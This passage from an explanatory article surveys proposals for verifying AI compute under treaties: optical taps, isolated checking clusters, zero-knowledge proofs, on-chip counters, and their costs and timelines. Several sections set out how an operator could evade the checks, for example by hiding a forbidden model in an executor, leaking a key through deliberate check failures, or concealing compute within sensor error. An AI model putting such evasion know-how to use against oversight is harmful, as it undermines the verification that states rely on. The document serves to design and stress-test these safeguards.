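The light could still carry a message, perhaps in tiny changes of wavelength or in the timing of the pulses. The operator therefore sends the tap's output through a Chinese gateway that turns the light into an electrical signal and back, which removes any message in the wavelength. It can also send the hashes on in batches or at random times. So that the Americans can check that the gateway hasn't changed the hashes, another splitter returns the gateway's output to the American device for comparison.

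Months later, the Americans choose some hashes at random, including those that cover the recipe. They send this challenge to a guarded, isolated room inside the data centre. The room holds three small computer clusters, one trusted by China, one by the United States, and one by a third party. The clusters should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw doesn't defeat all three.

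The operator has to supply the matching traffic, and splitters give every cluster the same copy. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, re-runs the request on the declared model and decides whether the rules allowed the work. The clusters release a result only if they agree.

The Chinese cluster is there to stop the American cluster from leaking Chinese secrets. It gives the Americans no assurance, since a cheating operator could make it approve anything. The Chinese could also use it to block an incriminating result, but a disagreement between the clusters triggers an investigation, so the Americans would still know something was wrong. The third cluster could help show which side was at fault.

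### Why both sides can inspect glass

A rival can hide an unwanted function among a chip's billions of transistors. The simplest fibre splitter, however, is just fused glass, so the inspector only needs to confirm that it contains no electronics.

One-way links are almost as simple. An optical isolator lets light through in only one direction. As an extra precaution, Cankaya would put only a laser at the sending end and only a light detector at the receiving end, so the receiver has nothing to send a signal with. The prover can place splitters on both sides of the isolator to watch for light travelling the wrong way.

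Both sides could also take a splitter or isolator to a laboratory at short notice and cut it open. Cankaya wants these parts to be replaceable while the system is running, so that inspections don't interrupt the data centre. An earlier post by Cankaya describes this approach as placing the root of trust in physics. However, the fibres prove only where the data goes, and the computers at each end still have to process it correctly.

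### A fast chip that doesn't know the answer

The most secure computer for a side to trust would be small and simple, but re-running a language model takes a fast, complicated accelerator. Cankaya's overview splits the work between an "instructor", which the side trusts, and an "executor", which it doesn't.

The instructor gives the executor the model and the recorded request but not the recorded answer, then checks the executor's answer against the recorded one. As in Cankaya's two-tap scheme, a rigged executor can't repeat an answer it has never seen. Cankaya argues that it can pass only by doing the computation correctly.

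One possible exception is a rigged executor with a hidden copy of a forbidden model. If the Chinese operator secretly answered the request with that model, the executor could run it instead of the declared one and produce the matching answer. It would need enough hidden storage for the weights and a way to detect when to switch models. The Americans could make this harder by choosing the executor themselves at random, wiping its memory before each session, and mixing in requests with answers they already knew.

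Researchers have built simpler systems that follow the same principle. Tom's Hardware reports that Garg's team designed a chip that produces a proof with every result, and a separate module that checks the proofs, so the user doesn't have to trust the chip. Another team's project, TrustGuard, puts a small "sentry" between an untrusted processor and the outside world. The sentry repeats the processor's arithmetic and blocks any output it can't confirm. According to Cankaya's overview, the prototype took 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for formal verification.

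Neither system had to satisfy two rival states, because each assumed a single trusted checker. An earlier project, SAFER PATH, spread the work over several untrusted processors, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so a flaw in one core would presumably have been in all of them. Aircraft and spacecraft also compare the results of several computers, mostly to catch accidental faults rather than sabotage.

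### Mathematical proofs in place of computers

Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually make the isolated room unnecessary. Such a proof uses cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The Chinese operator could prove that its declared model turned the recorded request into the recorded answer, while keeping the weights secret. The Americans could check the proof on their own computers at home, so none of their devices would have to process Chinese secrets to re-run the model.

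Creating these proofs is slow. Cankaya's overview cites a system called zkLLM that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. That is about 108 proofs a day for each GPU. Because the verifier needs only a random sample, Cankaya calculates that even this speed could be useful for a fleet of 200,000 GPUs:

| GPUs making proofs | Share of the fleet | Proofs a day | A day without failures rules out violations above (95% confidence) |
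|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005% | 1,100 | 0.28% of requests |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

Leading models have far more than 13 billion weights. If the time for each proof grows with the square root of the model's size, as zkLLM's results suggest, a model 100 times as large would need ten times as many GPUs for the same guarantee. This extrapolates far beyond the models on which zkLLM was tested.

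The proofs also work with whole numbers rather than rounded fractions, so the proved answer may differ slightly from the real one, and someone could hide data in the difference. Most current methods also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. Cankaya thinks the proofs could replace the isolated room only if these problems become manageable.

### Problems that remain

Nobody has built Cankaya's full system. The draft doesn't yet specify how to install the taps and clusters, how to power them without opening another path for data, or which device should feed data into the isolated room. The system also needs physical monitoring at every site and reveals nothing about data centres unknown to the verifier.

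A malicious American cluster could also leak information by failing on purpose. If it gives a wrong verdict, no result leaves the room, and the Americans can learn something from its absence. If the agreement tolerates one failure in every 1,000 checks, the cluster can send one of 1,000 messages, or about 10 bits, by choosing which check fails. It could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 failures. Cankaya proposes a limit on failures, but a limit low enough to protect a key might be too strict to allow for ordinary faults.

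The design works best if everything leaving a pod follows predictably from what went in. Cankaya doesn't know how much of the maintenance and file traffic an operator could make reproducible. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a less demanding test, which also doesn't require either side to trust the other's hardware. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room for hidden data.

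Information theory can measure how much hidden data an output could carry. If a computation gives an output a probability *p*, the output contains −log₂ *p* bits that the computation doesn't determine. That is one bit for a word with a probability of 50% and about 0.0145 bits for a word with a probability of 99%. An answer of 1,000 words could therefore hide up to 1,000 bits if each word had a probability of 50%, but only about 15 bits if each had a probability of 99%. The prover can show that the leak is small even if it can't reproduce every word exactly.

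Checkable chips would avoid some of these difficulties, especially if both sides could trust one device instead of using three that check each other. But the published scanning results cover much older kinds of chips than today's accelerators, and the nuclear research gives little reason to expect quick agreement on complex electronics.

Small chips are more realistic to scan, and Cankaya's design needs them too. Each side's instructor could be a small processor with an open design, made in an older factory on its own territory and scanned by its own laboratories. That would be much easier than persuading a rival to trust the processor. But an older factory may not be able to make a network tap that is fast enough, at least for the busiest links.

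### Trials that could decide between the two approaches

The red-team experiment still needs to be repeated on a leading AI chip to show whether such chips can be checked. Laboratories would receive altered and unaltered chips without knowing which were which, and would have to scan whole dies rather than selected areas. They would report how many alterations they missed, how many false alarms they raised, and how long each chip took to scan. If they found all 300 alterations in a varied set, they could be 95% confident of missing fewer than 1% of similar ones. If the scan took months or missed alterations that the red team had made cheaply, states would have little reason to base a treaty on scanned chips.

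Cankaya's design needs to be tested with a working prototype and two opposing teams. One team would operate a pod and try to run a forbidden model without being detected. The other would supply the tap and one of the checking clusters, and try to smuggle out a secret planted in the pod's data. The prototype should also run for months on ordinary traffic to show how often innocent faults stop a result. A trial by American and Chinese laboratories, each using chips made in its own country, would be the most convincing, because neither government would have to trust the other's report of the outcome.

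## Precision, cost and time to deploy compared

Harack et al. and Baker et al. both compare on-chip and off-chip checks directly, and they largely agree. On-chip checks are closest to the computing, but they may require new chips and the cooperation of companies that guard their designs. Off-chip devices capture less information about the computing, but rival states are more likely to agree on them.

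Harack and colleagues put more weight on enforcement. AI chips are easy to count, come from a few suppliers and differ from the chips in most other products, so governments can regulate them without affecting much else. A check inside the chip can also lead directly to a penalty, such as an expired licence. They add that the density of leading chips gives some protection against attackers with few resources, who might be able to alter a simple chip from an older factory. Small checking processors made in older factories are easier for inspectors to examine, but may also be easier to tamper with.

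The two groups differ most on precision. Baker and colleagues think off-chip checks suit agreements in which a small amount of undeclared computing isn't a major concern. Harack and colleagues expect their shared data centre to allow detailed checks, because it would test the recorded data itself instead of inferring the work from power or heat. Part of the disagreement comes from the variety of off-chip devices:

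| | On-chip features | Network taps and re-runs | Power and heat sensors | Guarantee processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they see | Code and data in memory | Traffic on the tapped links | How hard the chips are working | Each accelerator's traffic |
| Error margin | Potentially the smallest, but unlimited if somebody breaks the chip's security | Small for recorded traffic; no view of work behind the tap | Probably the largest | Small for traffic; partly estimated for work inside the accelerator |
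| Fit to existing chips | Good for location checks, poor for most others | Good between servers | Good | Uncertain |
| Who must be trusted | Chip designer and factory | Each side's own suppliers, plus guards | Sensor maker, plus guards | Processor maker and whoever checks the seal |
| Readiness | Location prototype; meters and locks need research | Many parts on sale; full system not built | Coarse readings available; precise accounting unsolved | Early prototypes of some parts |

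### What a 5% error could hide

A cluster of 10,000 chips running continuously for 30 days uses 7.2 million chip-hours. If sensors can be wrong by 5%, an operator could hide 360,000 of them, which is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. Assume that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The hidden work would then be:

360,000 × 3,600 × (4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ operations

This is almost enough to train BLOOM, a large language model released in 2022, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations according to figures that Ansari cites. But it is very little by current standards: at the same speed, Meta's 16,000 H100s would have performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 54 days of training Llama 3. An operator hiding 5% of the smaller cluster would need almost five years to perform that many.

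Ansari also cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. If this has continued since Llama 3 came out in 2024, the largest training runs of late 2026 would use around 10²⁷ operations. By this rough extrapolation, the hidden month's work would be about one two-thousandth of a leading run.

The same percentage error is more serious when a country has more chips. A country with a million chips could hide 5 × 10²⁵ operations a month, and in two months would reach 10²⁶, the threshold in the former US reporting rule. It would have to combine hidden capacity from many sites, and Harack and colleagues assume that this kind of training will become practical.

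Better algorithms have a similar effect, because they reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose that amount halves every year. A verifier who accepts a 5% error today would have to halve the error every year just to keep the operator from secretly training a more capable model. If the number of chips also doubled every year, the error would have to fall by three-quarters:

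| Years from now | Acceptable error if algorithms improve | If the number of chips also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| 2 | 1.25% | 0.31% |
| 3 | 0.63% | 0.08% |

Baker and colleagues therefore expect off-chip checks to be most useful in the early years of an agreement. The checks could remain useful for longer if society became better at withstanding harm from AI.

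Even 5% may be hard to achieve. A meter can measure electricity accurately, but the verifier still has to work out how much computing the electricity powered. Baker and colleagues report that chips can do useful work at anywhere from less than 1% to around 90% of their peak speed. This share, called utilization, depends on the job, the hardware and the software.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 chips declares 10²⁵ operations, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second. If the verifier assumes 40% utilization, the declared work would take 6.9 million chip-hours. If the operator secretly achieved 42%, it would take only 6.6 million. An error of two percentage points in the utilization estimate would therefore hide almost 5% of the cluster's time.

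The verifier could be stricter and assume 50%, which Baker and colleagues say is already common in training. But an honest operator who achieved only 40% could account for just 5.6 million chip-hours and would appear to be cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest the verifier could help such operators run their chips more efficiently, perhaps for a fee. Between rival states, this would mean giving technical help to a competitor.

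Random errors are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out. If 10,000 sensors each had an independent error of about 5%, the error in their total would be about 0.05%. But a wrong assumption about utilization skews the estimate for every chip in the same direction, so adding more sensors of the same kind won't correct it. Conditions in the building also matter. Meta found that Llama 3's training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day.

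Ansari found no published study that measures how often power monitoring mistakes other work for AI training. Classifiers using several kinds of data have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but researchers haven't systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work.

A counter on the chip would avoid most of these estimates. If it were secure, it could be almost exact, but an operator who broke its security could make it report any total.

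Even a perfect counter would miss work done on chips that don't have one. Harack and colleagues imagine a foolproof system that covers 80% of a prover's hardware. In the 10,000-chip cluster, the other 2,000 chips could do four times as much hidden work as a 5% error over the whole cluster would allow. They say that whether this is tolerable depends on the political reasons for the agreement, and that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. For the first few years after on-chip features arrive, the older chips without them could easily matter more than how precisely the new chips are measured.

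### The links that taps can't reach

A network tap would work best right beside each accelerator, where it could record nearly everything going in and out. But the accelerator's memory sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no cable between them to tap. Links between neighbouring accelerators, such as Nvidia's proprietary NVLink, carry around a terabyte per second. Baker and colleagues conclude that tapping either connection would require replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the machine. That would probably take the chipmaker's help, and it would remove much of the advantage of a retrofit.

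Links between servers are easier to tap because they carry around 100 gigabytes per second and use more open designs. However, a tap there misses traffic between chips in the same server, and a tap between racks also misses traffic between servers in the same rack. A rack of 72 accelerators could run a forbidden model with only short questions and answers crossing the tap. At the speed assumed above, the rack could also perform 7.5 × 10²² operations a month, enough to train a model like BLOOM in about eight months.

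These slower links still carry too much data to store. A fully used link carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. If the 10,000 chips sat in 1,250 servers with one such link each, the taps could collect 10.8 million terabytes a day, so they would have to sample the data or reduce it to hashes. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to use a cluster's internal traffic, even when well sampled, to confirm that the cluster ran only the declared work.

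The system Cankaya describes in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoids much of this difficulty by recording what enters and leaves a group of chips, then re-running a sample. The aim is to identify every forward pass (each time a model processes an input). Cankaya thinks totals such as the number of operations used in training reveal too little about whether a developer followed detailed rules.

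For recorded traffic, this approach could be much more precise than a power meter. If 3,000 reliable random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the records are false. But these checks cannot detect work that never crosses the tap. To limit such work, the verifier would still need power readings or memory tests, and the precision of the whole system would depend on them.

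### What replacement and retrofits would cost

To illustrate the cost of replacing insecure chips, Baker and colleagues use the example of 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, a total of $120 billion. According to Cankaya's overview, devices added around existing chips should cost less than 10% as much as the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. For the same 4 million chips, those limits would be $12 billion and $1.2 billion. The percentages are a target based on what Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept, not the price of a working system.

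The figures for chips are also old. The 4 million comes from an estimate of Nvidia's data-centre GPU shipments in 2023, and the price is from the same year. One forecast had shipments of the H100 alone rising from 500,000 that year to at least 1.5 million in 2024. A replacement programme in late 2026 would have to cover several more years of production, including newer models. The second row below assumes 10 million chips at $40,000 each to show how quickly the cost could grow; neither number is a count or a market price:

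| | Replace every chip | Add devices at 10% | Add devices at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million chips at $30,000 | $120 billion | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 10 million chips at $40,000 | $400 billion | $40 billion | $4 billion |

The comparison exaggerates the cost of on-chip verification, because owners replace their chips every few years anyway. If chips last five years and their ages are evenly spread, the average chip has half its life left, so scrapping all 4 million at once would waste about $60 billion. A government willing to wait for normal replacement would avoid most of that loss and pay mainly for designing and adding the new features. On-chip verification is therefore most expensive when states need it quickly, or when someone finds a permanent flaw in chips already in use.

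The cheapest on-chip check for export control is a timed location check. It can use keys that recent chips already contain, so owners of those chips would need only to update the firmware rather than replace the chips.

Cankaya's 1% target may be hard to meet. For a $2.2 million rack of 72 chips, about $22,000 would have to cover taps, storage and computers to re-run the work, even before the cost of guards. Re-running 3% of a training run would alone exceed that budget if the verifier's computers cost as much as the prover's. Inference is cheaper to check because a much smaller sample can be enough.

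Re-runs are far more expensive if the verifier has to emulate a chip it doesn't trust. One expert told Baker and colleagues that emulating an AI chip costs roughly 10,000 times as much as using the real one. At that rate, a verifier spending 1% of the prover's computing budget could emulate only one in a million of the prover's operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover instead convert its programs to run on the verifier's chips, although exact reproduction is harder on different hardware.

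Better precision would also require more devices. Baker and colleagues think a small error margin might take a sensor or tap for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. With one device per 72-chip rack, 4 million chips would need only about 56,000 devices, but the errors would be larger.

### How long each approach would take

Harack and colleagues expect any new on-chip feature to need at least a few years of lead time. Ansari uses CNAS estimates that leading companies would take 18 months to four years to develop the features, which would then take another four years to become widespread. If work had begun in April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, the features would become widespread sometime between late 2031 and spring 2034.

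Ansari argues that governments may not have that long. They can demand new features only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all advanced chips. China is trying to build its own industry, and developers are learning to train models across scattered sites. Ansari puts the end of this opportunity at about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one:

| Development time | If the opportunity ends in 2032 | If it ends in 2036 |
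|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Ready just in time | Ready about four years early |
| Four years | About two years late | Ready about two years early |

Even the faster schedule would miss 2032 if work started two years late. Still, Ansari's dates are scenarios, and the opportunity would probably fade gradually. Chips that already had the features would keep them, but new manufacturers could sell chips without them.

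The same argument applies to FlexHEG, even though its checking processor is outside the AI chip. Ansari classes both FlexHEG and on-chip counting as "requires R&D" and gives them the same development time. The argument applies less to network taps, because a verifier needs access to the data centre more than influence over the chipmaker. A tap could work as well with Huawei chips as with Nvidia chips. Finding hidden data centres would still become harder as more factories became able to make advanced chips.

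Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months. Months may be realistic for installation, since 500 teams could finish 56,000 racks in about 16 weeks if each team could equip and check one rack a day. But installation couldn't start until engineers had built the system and independent teams had tried to break it. It seems safer to plan a treaty around the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues allow.

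More funding might shorten the time to deployment. Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware-based mechanisms generally in 2025. Together, those sums are near the low end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate for developing FlexHEG alone.

Governments could start with simpler checks. Ansari rates coarse power monitoring, physical inspections and the records cloud companies already keep as deployable now. Software for location checks and chip registries should be possible in the near term. The cloud companies' records are useful mainly for rules within one country. Ansari thinks inspections, power monitoring and chip registries would also suit a treaty, because they resemble the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But a treaty would also need mechanisms that require much more research, such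 as on-chip counters.

### Using both, and in what order

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with methods that are closer to being ready and adding on-chip checks later, if chipmakers can secure them. The two approaches could then back each other up, as long as they didn't miss the same violations. But false alarms would add up. If each approach gave a false alarm in 1% of months, the verifier would have to investigate one in about 2% of months.

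Combining confidential computing with a network tap can also cause technical trouble, because confidential computing may encrypt the data that chips exchange, leaving the tap to record only encrypted traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the encryption keys with computers that the prover supervises, or leaving confidential computing off during normal work. Harack and colleagues propose a separate key for each job, which the prover could reveal later without exposing the chip's permanent key. They warn that complicated combinations of cryptographic systems can fail in new ways.

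Ansari would choose the method according to how much the parties trust each other. Regulators could adapt the counters already on AI chips for domestic rules, where cloud companies are likely to cooperate. These counters would be weak against a determined attacker, so Ansari would wait for sealed guarantee processors before a treaty. Ansari also proposes starting with domestic regulation, then moving to bilateral controls and finally a multilateral treaty, and says that nuclear agreements also developed from bilateral to multilateral. But the multilateral Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, four years before the first US–Soviet agreements limiting nuclear missiles.

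Verifiers could also start collecting evidence before they know how to analyse all of it. In Cankaya's design, the prover hands over hashes straight away, but verifiers could wait for better methods, such as zero-knowledge proofs, to check them. Baker and colleagues make a similar suggestion for programs whose code is hard to check with current methods. A state considering a violation would have to worry about what a better test might reveal in five years. Delayed checking only works if the prover keeps the data, and a violation may be discovered only after the forbidden model has done harm.

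The main argument against starting early is that a weak system can create false confidence. Ansari warns that this could delay better mechanisms, and says laws shouldn't rely on ones that don't yet work. States might also agree to limits they would otherwise have refused. If they believed a system would catch 90% of violations when it caught only 30%, an honest state could fall behind a cheating one without knowing it.

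Keeping some details of the system secret might deter cheating for a while, because the prover couldn't be sure which tricks would work. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find the system's flaws. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some checks and keeping others confidential.

Governments could reduce the danger by agreeing only to limits that they can measure accurately enough to enforce. If the sensors have a 5% error, the operator of the 10,000-chip cluster could secretly reach 10²⁴ operations in about two months, but would need 16 years to reach 10²⁶. The same sensors could therefore be good enough to enforce the higher limit at that site but almost useless for enforcing the lower one.
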